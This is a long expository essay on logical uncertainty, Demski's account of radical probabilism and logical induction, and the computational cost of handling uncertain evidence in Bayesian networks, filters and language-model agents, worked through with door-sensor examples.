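Betting arguments require the reasoner to have the same superhuman knowledge. If the number is composite and a bookmaker has found its factors, he can charge her 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, knowing it will never pay. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Hacking later suggested requiring P(A) to be no greater than P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. That would permit a credence of 99%, but as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify what her credences should be before she has a proof.

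### The motive that Jeffrey lacked

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski treats logical uncertainty as the main reason to accept the view. He says he can't imagine being very interested in it otherwise, and he is impressed that Jeffrey reached so many of the right conclusions by other means. The bookmaker argument for conditioning requires the bookmaker to know how the agent will update. The agent often can't know this herself, even if she runs on a fixed program and has read every line of it, because she can't always predict a computation's output before finishing it. For example, she may not be able to say how she would respond to a convincing proof of a surprising theorem until she has thought about it.

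Jeffrey knew about the problem of logical uncertainty, but he didn't use it to argue for radical probabilism. Garrabrant and colleagues report that in 1983 he and Garber speculated that a solution would shed light on the "problem of old evidence". For example, astronomers had long known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and they counted this as strong support for the theory. Conditioning cannot account for that support, because they were already certain of the oddity. They had discovered that the theory implied it.

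A defender of conditioning may reply that a reasoner can treat proofs as observations. She would give credences to mathematical sentences as if they were separate facts about the world, and condition each time somebody proves a theorem. Demski objects that her credences might never settle. Suppose she gives a conjecture A even odds. A colleague proves "if A, then B", where B is a claim she considers as likely as not if A is true. This eliminates half the cases in which A is true, so her odds on A fall to 1 to 2. He then proves "if not A, then C", where C is a claim she considers as likely as not if A is false, and her odds return to even. If he never runs out of suitable theorems, he can repeat this forever without telling her anything false.

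She could ask why he chose to show her these theorems, just as the contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle should ask why the host opened door 3. But she would need credences about how he chooses. Demski says that even without a troublemaker, an ordinary stream of theorems would keep moving her credences up and down by substantial amounts. He also says that no computable prior guarantees convergence when observations can be logical combinations of claims, though he adds that this theorem has many caveats.

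### A market in sentences

Logical induction is a different solution, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It treats credences as prices. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket on each sentence of a formal language. The ticket is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The days are steps in a computation, and she may compute for longer on later days.

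A deductive process runs alongside the market, producing a list of proved theorems that can only grow. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner who relied only on this list could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when a proof appeared. Her prices would eventually be right for every theorem, but they would be useless until the proofs appeared.

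To do better, she has to withstand traders. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, which sets how many tickets to buy or sell depending on the prices so far. The time needed to produce the strategy for day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the usual mathematical standard for a feasible computation. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one, in quantities equal to the difference in price.

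Many tickets will never pay out, because neither the sentence nor its negation has a proof. So we instead value a trader's holdings in every possible "world". A world is an assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed by day n true. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, paying 5 dollars in total. If "A or B" then appears on the list, the tickets are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. The trader has gained at least 5 dollars, even if nobody ever proves either sentence on its own.

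A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days n and all worlds that fit the list for day n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day can be down by at most $4.50, on day 9. From day 10, it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of market prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. This condition, called the logical induction criterion, is stricter than a ban on Dutch books, since a trader can exploit the market without being sure of a profit. But it doesn't rule out exploitation by traders with more computing power. One of Demski's readers worried that a much larger bookmaker could work out how an agent would change her mind and take her money. Demski replied that only bookmakers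 with polynomial-time strategies count.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process and give an algorithm for one. The algorithm relies on every trader having prices at which it would make no trades. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − p tickets on a sentence when the price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling, does nothing at a price of 60 cents.

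The algorithm combines many traders into a single "supertrader" and adds more of them each day. Suppose a second trader would buy 0.9 − p tickets, and the supertrader gives it half the weight of the first. Together they want to buy

(0.6 − p) + 0.5 × (0.9 − p) = 1.05 − 1.5p tickets,

which is zero at a price of 70 cents. At that price the first trader sells a tenth of a ticket and the second buys a tenth of a ticket, so the supertrader neither gains nor loses. The algorithm also limits how much each trader can lose, because otherwise one trader's losses could conceal another's unlimited gains.

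This works only if small changes in price produce small changes in what a trader buys. The sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why. If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Logical induction requires strategies to be continuous functions of the prices, so any trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

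Some readers objected that a defender of conditioning could describe each day's change in prices as conditioning on some message. Demski agrees that one can always find likelihood ratios that fit the change, but says they play no part in calculating it. Suppose one trader bets on the fact that sentences priced at 90 cents turn out true slightly less than 90% of the time. Its bets push those prices down towards 89 cents while other traders push prices in other directions, and the algorithm looks for a set of prices at which all these pressures balance. There may be several such sets. We can work out likelihood ratios only after the algorithm has picked one, just as we can construct an event from the merchant's reaction to the cloth only after seeing that reaction.

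The algorithm is far too slow to use. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes the algorithm as computable though inefficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". One could speed up an inductor by making it withstand only traders that need at most about n² steps, but it would then miss patterns that take longer to find. The algorithm also does not select which questions to spend computation on. The quick test is the better choice for someone who needs to know today whether a number is prime.

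### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. In the limit the prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, but before that they can be incoherent. On day 17, an inductor might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% given B, so the theory's definition of conditional probability caps it at 100%. Logical induction therefore also relaxes static rationality, which Jeffrey kept.

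We can still use conditioning to add an axiom, because an inductor's prices conditional on the new axiom form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus the new one.

Suppose a program quickly writes out an endless list of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. An inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proof will not appear until long afterwards. If the price stayed lower, a trader could keep buying underpriced tickets and profit when the proofs appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, begins to believe new ones before checking them.

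A similar result holds for lists of sentences that seem random. If a tenth of the sentences are true, and no feasible strategy can pick out a part of the list with a different share of true sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. This applies to claims that a remote digit of pi is a 7, assuming that nobody can efficiently predict such digits.

Prime numbers are easier than digits of pi in this respect. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published an exact test for primality that runs in polynomial time. A trader can use this test, so on an endless list of written-out numbers, an inductor's price on day n for "the nth number is prime" would eventually come close to 0 or 1. But all these theorems concern endless lists or the distant future, and they give no useful limit on how long an inductor takes to become reliable. They don't imply that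 today's price for one particular 100-digit number should be 99 cents.

#### Calibration

Demski credits logical induction with calibration, but the theorem has a condition. From a list of sentences that the axioms can all prove or disprove, we select those to which the inductor assigns a probability of about 80% when their turn comes. If there are infinitely many of them and the share that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If the share never converges, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but may be far from it in between.

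Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem using sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is entirely true or entirely false, depending on whether some remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. Yet after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly everything she has priced at 50 cents will have been true. A stronger result is that the inductor's average error goes to zero on a list where a feasible computation can settle each sentence before the inductor has to price the next one.

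#### Self-trust

Exact self-trust cannot hold for the sentence about its own price, so Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker version. Roughly, conditional on a sentence's later price being above p, the inductor's present price for that sentence is at least about p. The theorem uses a slightly blurred cutoff at p, so it never depends on the exact later price. The price of the self-referential sentence settles near 50 cents, where a continuous trading strategy cannot exploit which side of 50 cents the price is on. The martingale condition also holds approximately.

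The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalisation should approach certainty that it always holds. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for all generalisations about numbers if its beliefs are also coherent in the limit, so logical induction gives up Gaifman's requirement.

### Theorems go in as certainties

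A reasoner can therefore revise her credences without observing anything and without following conditioning or Jeffrey's rule. But logical induction still requires its inputs to be certain. Once a theorem appears on the list, a ticket on it is worth a dollar in every remaining world. Nothing can remove the theorem from the list, and the list attaches no probabilities to its entries.

Suppose the list comes from a database of proofs, and a bug in the checking software lets through a false claim that our 100-digit number is prime. Traders can gain without limit by buying tickets on "prime" for as long as the price stays below a dollar, so the criterion forces the price towards a dollar, however many quick tests the number later fails. Similarly, if the merchant had conditioned on "green" by candlelight, no later observation could have lowered her probability for green.

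Demski says that longer thinking does not imply uncertain evidence in exactly Jeffrey's sense. He uses the example of a number that is probably prime to make the narrower point that a heuristic can raise one credence to a level below 100%, and the reasoner then has to adjust others to match, such as her credence that an encryption key built from the number is secure. She can use Jeffrey's rule for that if the test result doesn't change how likely she thinks the key is to be secure if the number is prime, or if it is not. Her 99% credence that the number is prime is a result of her own thinking, whereas the merchant's 70% for green was a response to something she saw.

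One of Demski's readers asked what distinguishes an influence that corrupts an inductor's thinking from one that doesn't. People who think a problem through also read, talk to others and look at the world, and an inductor trusts its deductive process as a source of truth. An inductor can distrust prices that a hardware fault has corrupted, but the criterion doesn't similarly protect it against errors in its deductive process's list, because that list determines what the tickets are worth.

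### Two inductors that disagree

Coherence alone may not be enough reason to trust a reasoning process. Demski argues that meeting the logical induction criterion isn't enough either, because two logical inductors need not trust each other, even if one has had vastly longer to think. This was a reply to another reader, who had suggested that for a logical inductor, a "virtuous" process is basically any process that meets the criterion.

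Two inductors come to trust each other on matters where both get enough feedback, such as checkable predictions about the world, though Demski says he is relying on an unpublished theorem for this. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, no proof will ever show that one of the inductors was wrong about it. Each inductor's price for the sentence still converges, but the two prices may converge to different values. Demski sees no reason why either inductor should then treat the other's opinion as the result of good reasoning. An inductor eventually trusts its own reasoning, but that gives us no grounds for choosing between two inductors that disagree.

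### A teacher's odds

In a further dialogue, which Demski wrote in reply to a reader, Jeffrey's character argues that if a machine can change its credences by thinking, its designers can't cleanly separate propositions about its sensors from propositions it reasons about internally. He concludes that they might as well let a programmer or teacher enter virtual evidence about any proposition, including propositions about how to think, and suggests that this could matter for AI safety.

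A teacher would find it hard to give such feedback to a standard model of an ideal learner like Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of observations by weighing all the programs that might have produced it. The teacher can influence that learner only by adding to the sequence. Virtual evidence lets the teacher adjust a belief more directly. Suppose a machine is 90% confident that a shortcut in its reasoning is sound, and a teacher who thinks it relies too much on such shortcuts enters a likelihood ratio of 1:3. The machine's odds on the shortcut fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and its credence falls to 75%. The teacher can do this without finding a case in which the shortcut fails, even if the machine has no prior opinion about what teachers tend to say.

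In the dialogue, the defender of conditioning concedes that this seems a useful way to train a system, but suspects there is also a fully Bayesian way to do it. Demski continued this line of work in a 2020 post on learning normativity and in two 2025 posts, *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* and *Legitimate Deliberation*.

A reader gave an example of what the defender might mean. His neighbour phones to say she is 99% sure that his burglar alarm went off. He need not update by a ratio of 99:1, because she may be badly calibrated or relying on something he already knows. He can instead work out how probable such a call would be with and without a burglary, and condition on the call. A machine that only multiplies its odds by the teacher's ratio cannot make these corrections, so a careless teacher could mislead it as easily as a faulty proof could mislead an inductor.

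Demski replies that conditioning on messages requires the machine's probability distribution to include a model of everything that might distort them. The usual guarantees for conditioning also require the true state of the world to be among the machine's hypotheses, and he thinks the world is too big for that. For the burglar alarm, the reader seems to have the stronger argument, since people usually have some idea of how reliable their neighbours are. Feedback about how to reason is harder to treat as a message to condition on, because the machine would have to judge the teacher's reliability using the same reasoning that the teacher is trying to correct.

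## A robot with a faulty door sensor, and what uncertainty costs to compute

A machine can be certain that a neighbour phoned about an alarm while treating the call as weak evidence of a burglary. A robot can treat its sensor readings the same way. Suppose it starts with even odds that a door is open, and its sensor reads "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. An "open" reading is three times as probable with the door open, so it raises the odds to 3:1, or a credence of 0.75. If the sensor's errors are independent between readings, a second "open" raises the odds to 9:1 and the credence to 0.90.

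The robot is never certain that the door is open, because its sensor is unreliable. But it is certain of what the sensor read, so it doesn't need Jeffrey's rule. It conditions on "the first reading was 'open'", a proposition to which it had already given a probability of 0.4.

### When agreement suggests a fault

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the sensor is stuck and reads "open" whatever the door does. The robot has to consider four cases: an open or a shut door, with a working or a stuck sensor. They start at 0.45 each for the working sensor and 0.05 each for the stuck one. After one "open" reading, the robot multiplies each case by the probability of that reading:

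- open door, working sensor: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27;
- shut door, working sensor: 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09;
- open door, stuck sensor: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05;
- shut door, stuck sensor: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

These add up to 0.46, of which 0.32 is for the open door, so the robot's credence that the door is open is 0.32 / 0.46, or about 0.70. The rest of the calculation is in the table.

| "Open" readings in a row | Door open, if the sensor cannot stick | Door open, if it may be stuck | Sensor stuck |
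|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The third "open" reading makes the robot less confident that the door is open. Even in front of an open door, a working sensor would read "open" four times in a row only 13% of the time, whereas a stuck one always would. As the run gets longer, the robot becomes more confident that the sensor is stuck, and its credence that the door is open falls back toward 0.50.

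If the fifth reading is "shut", the robot's credence that the door is open rises from 0.68 to 0.98. A stuck sensor cannot read "shut", so this reading rules out the fault and shows that the four earlier readings came from a working sensor. Together those four give odds of 81:1 that the door is open, and the single "shut" only halves those odds.

A designer who attached a fixed likelihood ratio to each reading could not reproduce this. The right ratio for the first "open", allowing for the fault, is about 2.3. If the robot applied that ratio to every "open" reading, its credence that the door is open would reach 0.84 after two readings and 0.96 after four. As with repeated looks at a blurred test strip, the right ratio for each reading depends on the earlier ones, and the robot tracks that dependence through its credence in the fault.

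### The boundary of the machine

The defender of conditioning in Demski's dialogue saw no reason to give a machine uncertain observations. He claims that some bits eventually reach the main system, and that the system has to take them as given. He doesn't claim that hardware is infallible or that a camera gives direct access to the world.

This view still holds when the connection is noisy. Suppose the cable from the sensor flips 5% of the readings. The robot can condition on the reading that arrived, which is "open" with probability 0.59 if the door is open and 0.23 if it is shut. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 2.6, so if the robot assumes its sensor doesn't stick, one "open" reading raises its probability that the door is open to 0.72 instead of 0.75.

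Faults inside the main system are harder to deal with, because a flipped bit in memory could change the credence itself. The defender thinks it would be intractable for the core system to reason about its own hardware failures. He would handle them at a lower level, by repeating computations on separate hardware and comparing the results.

Jeffrey's character replies that this error-checking is then part of what makes the system rational. He also finds it rigid to run every computation a set number of times. He would attach a confidence to each result, raise it when another machine gets the same result, and repeat a computation only when the answer matters enough.

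Flexible checking can save computation. Suppose that a computation with a yes-or-no answer goes wrong 1% of the time, independently on each machine. Running it three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 0.03%. Running it twice, and a third time only if the first two outputs disagree, always gives the same answer as the vote but needs 2.02 runs on average instead of 3. A defender of conditioning can accept this argument for flexible checking, because the scheme still takes it as given that two outputs agreed.

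The defender then points out that his critic has not described a system without a boundary. A camera could send likelihood ratios instead of pictures, but the robot would have to take those ratios as given, so the boundary would be at the camera. Jeffrey's character concedes this but repeats his point that a machine that learns by thinking cannot cleanly separate sensory propositions from the rest. Demski likes the idea of abolishing the boundary, but he says he has not seen Jeffrey work out how to do without one.

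The door sensor example supports the defender. Because the robot has explicit propositions about readings and faults, it can work out what a fifth reading means after four others, which it could not do from a ratio alone. The critic is right that engineers choose where to put the boundary, and a different choice may suit a different machine. But he criticizes boundaries without offering the design an engineer needs.

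One of Demski's readers added that a machine is no longer a Bayesian updater if a message degrades after entering its updating machinery. That is fair as a definition, but every physical computer occasionally fails to meet it, so the defender's position depends on making such failures rare.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building a reliable computer from unreliable components, based on majority votes. Suppose that a calculation has 100 steps and each goes wrong 1% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is 37%. If three copies run in parallel and each takes the majority value of all three before every step, the next vote corrects any single error. The calculation goes wrong only if at least two copies fail at the same step. The probability of that is about 0.0003 per step, or 3% over the whole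 calculation. Five copies reduce it to about 0.1%.

The voting circuits can fail too, so the 1% above has to cover a copy's voter as well as its calculation. If all the copies fed into one final voter, the answer could be no more reliable than that voter. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, and treated a signal as "on" if nearly all the wires in the bundle were on. Every operation acts on whole bundles, and extra stages push a bundle that is mostly on closer to fully on. A large enough bundle makes failure as rare as the designer wants, as long as each component fails less than about 1% of the time.

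Von Neumann estimated that if components fail once in 200 operations, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Modern components fail far less often, so engineers can use much less redundancy. A common scheme for computer memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

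This kind of redundancy helps the defender, because the core system can reason as if its hardware were perfect. But it works only if the processors fail independently. Three processors running the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer, just as a stuck sensor will keep giving the same reading. A vote among processors also can't reveal that the door sensor is stuck. The robot still has to model that fault in its credences, and computing with them takes additional computation.

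### One extra node for each uncertain input

Programmers usually store such credences in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading to it. Here, arrows run from "door" and "sensor stuck" to "reading". The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160 probabilities.

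Virtual evidence fits easily into such a network. Marchetti and Antonucci (2018) describe the standard method in *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks*. The programmer adds a yes-or-no node as a child of the uncertain variable, chooses the probability of "yes" for each state of that variable to match the required ratio, and sets the node to "yes". For a report that favours an open door by 4:1, the probability of "yes" could be 0.8 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. The robot then conditions on the new node in the ordinary way.

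*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses such nodes to calculate how strong evidence must be to produce a given conclusion. In one of its solutions, the evidence is a report of smoke with a likelihood ratio of about 8.1. A robot that starts at even odds and needs 95% confidence that a door is open before driving at it would have to reach odds of 19:1, which takes three "open" readings from a sensor that cannot stick.

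The extra node adds very little computation. The time for exact calculation grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, which is roughly the largest number of variables the algorithm must consider together. Marchetti and Antonucci note that attaching a child to a single variable does not change the treewidth.

Certainty would have simplified the network. Suppose the door affects whether there is a draught, whether the cat has escaped and whether the alarm is armed. If the robot is certain that the door is open, it can cut the arrows from the door and treat these three questions separately. If its credence is 0.90, the questions stay connected, because a draught makes it more probable that the door is open and therefore that the cat has escaped. *An Empirical Evaluation of Possible Variations of Lazy Propagation* (2012), which tests algorithms that exploit this kind of simplification,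 notes that they can handle uncertain evidence but gain less speed from it than from certain evidence.

### Hard even with perfect inputs

Inference in the network itself takes the most computation. Marchetti and Antonucci cite Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

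We can see why by imagining a panel of switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". A lamp lights if the switches satisfy every rule. We can easily draw this as a Bayesian network, with arrows from the switches to the rules and from the rules, through a chain of intermediate nodes, to the lamp. The probability that the lamp lights is above 0 exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Finding out whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so computing the probability is NP-hard too, even with no faulty sensor in the network.

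Approximate answers are also hard to compute. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to find a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2. If we had a quick method for doing this, we could use it to estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that the lamp is lit. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has switch 1 on, and we add that to the evidence. Otherwise, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has switch 1 off, and we add that instead. Repeating this for each switch would give us a complete solution whenever there is one, and it is easy to check whether the final setting works.

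The evidence in this argument, a lit lamp and the positions of some switches, is all certain, so an engineer who refuses to use uncertain observations still faces the difficulty. But these results concern the worst case, and many practical networks are easy to compute with.

### Two soft reports at once

Soft evidence, which gives the new probabilities of a variable directly, takes more computation to enter. For one variable, the programmer can convert it into virtual evidence, but Marchetti and Antonucci point out that this requires first calculating the variable's old probabilities. That calculation may be hard.

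With several reports, the amount of computation depends on whether the new probabilities must still hold after all the updates. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) distinguishes "fixed" soft evidence, which must keep its stated probability, from "not-fixed" soft evidence, which may shift in response to other evidence, and uses only the not-fixed kind. Fixed evidence takes more computation because adjusting one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

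Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine*, a paper from the expert-systems research of the 1980s, give a small example that we can adapt to the robot. The two pieces of evidence are "the light is on" and "the door is open", and the conclusion is "the room is empty". The probability that the light is on starts at 0.55, and the probability that the door is open starts at 0.40. New reports raise them to 0.70 and 0.80.

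The method is called iterative proportional fitting. It applies Jeffrey's rule to the light, then to the door, then to the light again, and so on until both probabilities are right. At each step, every entry in the table changes by

new entry = old entry × (required probability / current probability),

where the two probabilities are those of the value that the entry gives to the variable being adjusted.

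| | Start | Light set to 0.70 | Door set to 0.80 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, door open | 0.20 | 0.255 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| Light on, door shut | 0.35 | 0.445 | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| Light off, door open | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.275 | 0.251 |
| Light off, door shut | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| **Light on** | **0.55** | **0.70** | **0.671** | **0.70** |
| **Door open** | **0.40** | **0.388** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

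After one round, the credence about the light has slipped back to 0.671, but a second round brings both credences to within 0.001 of their targets. The procedure preserves the association between light and door, as measured by the odds ratio. This ratio, the product of the first and last entries divided by the product of the middle two, is 5/7 in every column. The room is empty with probability 0.25, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.80 in the four cases, so the credence that it is empty falls from 0.60 to 0.41.

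This is easy with a four-entry table, but Vaughan and colleagues point out that 19 pieces of evidence and one conclusion would need over a million entries. They expect much smaller tables in practice, because the procedure needs only evidence that is both relevant and uncertain.

*Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints* (Peng and Ding, 2012) addresses how to change a network's own tables permanently so that it meets new requirements. If the requirements can all be met together, iterative proportional fitting converges to the distribution that meets them with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original. But each step works through the full joint distribution. Peng and Ding estimate that a step takes about 2^n × 2^k operations for n yes-or-no variables and a requirement on k of them. For a requirement on a single variable, that is about 2 billion operations with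 30 variables and over 10^30 with 100.

The result may also no longer fit the network. In one of Peng and Ding's examples, A affects B and C, which both affect D. A requirement on A and D together creates a direct link between them that the diagram doesn't allow. Peng and Ding first repair this by adding the diagram as a requirement, which increases the result's divergence from the original distribution from 0.26 to 0.44. This version still uses the full joint distribution.

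Their less compute-intensive algorithm works on a small part of the network at a time and changes only the tables of the variables that a requirement mentions. It does not always find the closest distribution, but it can come very close. In an example with separate requirements on B and C, the divergence rises from 0.5708 to 0.5711.

### Faults that multiply

Modelling faults explicitly also takes more computation. The robot's belief state is its current probability distribution over the hidden states of its environment, and each sensor that may be stuck doubles the number of those states. One door and 20 such sensors give 2^21 states, or about 2 million.

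The robot does not always have to list every combination of door position and sensor conditions. If the faults are independent and the door never moves, it can suppose the door is open, work out how probable each sensor's readings are, multiply the results, and then do the same for a shut door. That takes about 80 terms (2 door positions × 20 sensors × 2 conditions) instead of 2 million.

The shortcut fails if the door may move between readings. When two sensors disagree over several minutes, one may be stuck or the door may have moved, so the robot cannot assess the sensors separately even if it supposes that the door is open now. It has to track combinations of faults or possible histories of the door. The number of either grows exponentially, so engineers usually approximate.

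### Passing messages

Judea Pearl's belief propagation algorithm avoids working with the full joint distribution by sending messages between neighbouring nodes. Each message summarises how the evidence on one side of a connection bears on the variable the two nodes share. When a node sends a message to a neighbour, it combines the messages it has received from all its other neighbours, so that no evidence goes straight back to the neighbour that supplied it.

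Jeffrey's character cites this algorithm in support of radical probabilism, because each node can be thought of as an expert who accepts likelihood ratios from others without knowing the evidence behind them. The defender says it is just an efficient way to do ordinary Bayesian calculations. Jeffrey's character concedes that people don't have to be radical probabilists to use it.

If the network has no loops, one pass in each direction gives exact answers. Dechter and Mateescu (2012), in *A Simple Insight into Iterative Belief Propagation's Success*, note that this takes time proportional to the size of the network. Programmers also run the algorithm on networks with loops, repeating it until the messages settle, but then the answers are not guaranteed to be exact.

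Programs that pass evidence around a loop can count it more than once. Suppose three programs track the same door and are connected in a ring. Only the first has a sensor, and it gets a single "open" reading worth 3:1. Its message goes to the second program, then to the third, and back to the first. The first program treats the returning message as independent evidence, multiplies it by its own 3:1 and sends out 9:1. The next circuit gives 27:1, and with further circuits the programs approach certainty from one reading.

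Dechter and Mateescu prove that if belief propagation ever gives a value probability 0, its true probability given the evidence is 0, even in a network with loops. For example, the algorithm can safely rule out that the sensor is stuck after it reads "shut". But the guarantee depends on zeros in the tables. If the designer allows a stuck sensor to read "shut" one time in a million, as someone who distrusts certainty might, the theorem no longer covers that conclusion. The algorithm can also miss values whose true probability is 0. In their experiments, it tended to be more accurate when the probabilities were extreme, which they think explains its success in decoding noisy transmissions.

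*The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (Coppola, 2024) uses belief propagation in a system meant to combine logical and statistical reasoning about text. The network consists of "and" and "or" gates, and one pass takes time proportional to N × 2^n, where N is the number of variables and n is the largest number of inputs to any gate. A thousand variables with three inputs each would need around 8,000 operations, compared with 2^1000 for a table of every combination. Coppola acknowledges that convergence was observed empirically but is not guaranteed.

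### Guessing many times

A particle filter replaces the full belief state with a sample of complete guesses, called particles. The robot might start with 1,000 particles. For each door position, 450 have a working sensor and 50 have a stuck one. After an "open" reading, the robot weights each particle by the probability of that reading. The total weight is 460, of which 320 belongs to particles with an open door, so the credence that the door is open is again 0.70. The robot then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights and, if the door may have moved, changes the door position in some of them before the next reading.

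The amount of computation in each step depends on the number of particles, not the number of possible states. The tradeoff is random error, and halving it typically takes four times as many particles. Two robots with the same sensor readings and working hardware might calculate probabilities of 0.67 and 0.69. So there is reason to doubt a machine's calculations even when it treats its inputs as certain.

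Rare faults are a bigger problem. If one sensor in 10,000 is stuck and the robot draws 1,000 particles at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them represents the fault. The robot then behaves as if its credence in the fault were 0, and no run of "open" readings can raise it. The designer can prevent this by adding extra low-weight particles for the fault, but only if she thought of the fault in advance.

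### Ranges instead of numbers

Credal networks instead reduce the work of finding exact probabilities to put into the network. They allow a range for each probability, and return the lowest and highest answers compatible with those ranges. Suppose the door sensor reads "open" between 50% and 70% of the time if the door is open, and between 10% and 30% if it is shut. If the robot starts at even odds, one "open" reading raises its credence that the door is open to between 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625 and 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

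Marchetti and Antonucci use this method for a physical test of a sprained knee ligament. In a trial with 40 patients, the test was positive for 17 of the 23 who had the sprain and 3 of the 17 who didn't. If we take these frequencies at face value, a positive result raises a prior probability of 0.20 to 0.51. But the trial was small, so they allow a range of 17/24 to 18/24 for the first rate and 3/18 to 4/18 for the second. The new probability then lies between about 0.44 and 0.53. (They print 1/3 for the lower limit, but their ranges give 0.44.)

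A range from 0 to 1 can express complete ignorance, as when a Monty Hall contestant has no view about the host's habits.

Using ranges makes the answers less definite and often makes the calculation harder. In a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables, ordinary updating is efficient. With ranges on several inputs, it stays efficient if every variable has two values, but Marchetti and Antonucci prove that it becomes NP-hard in general if variables can have three. A designer who adds "ajar" to "open" and "shut" could therefore lose that efficiency. If only one input has a range, the calculation remains about as hard as in an ordinary network.

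For the hard cases, they recommend an approximate algorithm based on linear programming. The ranges it computes always lie inside the true ones, so a robot that relies on it may treat its credence as more precise than the evidence allows.

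## Language-model agents that weigh what they read

The door robot's designers could measure how often its sensor reads "open" in front of a shut door. Designers rarely have such error rates for the sentences that an agent built on a large language model reads. Suppose a clinic uses such an agent to interview patients. The agent receives a patient's message, "I think I had a fever", a referral letter that doesn't mention a fever, and a temperature of 38.4 °C from a program that reads the patient's thermometer. All three are evidence about whether the patient had a fever, but they differ greatly in strength.

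### One long text

A language model takes a text and produces probabilities for how it continues. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes how programmers turn one into an agent. A program writes the agent's past actions and observations into a single text, the model continues that text, and another program picks an action out of the continuation. The text may label a passage as coming from the user or from a tool, but the format doesn't include the source's error rate. The agent also doesn't store a probability that the patient had a fever.

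An ideal reasoner could condition on the fact that the patient made this remark, as the robot conditions on a reading, if she knew how likely the remark is from a patient who had a fever and from one who didn't. A model trained on a lot of text may have learned that "I think" is weaker than "definitely", but its designers can't look up or set the weight it gives the phrase.

The form of the text can also affect the agent's choices. If a door never moves, a record of "open" then "shut" is the same evidence as a record of "shut" then "open". But the two records are different texts, and Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a model may respond to them differently.

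Agents also pass conclusions to one another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LProp* that later steps may treat an earlier guess as a fact. For example, one agent thinks a patient probably had a fever but writes "fever: yes" in its summary, which is all the next agent sees. Rounding a credence of 0.999 up to 1 does little harm, but the first agent may have rounded up 0.6.

### Half weight for a hedge

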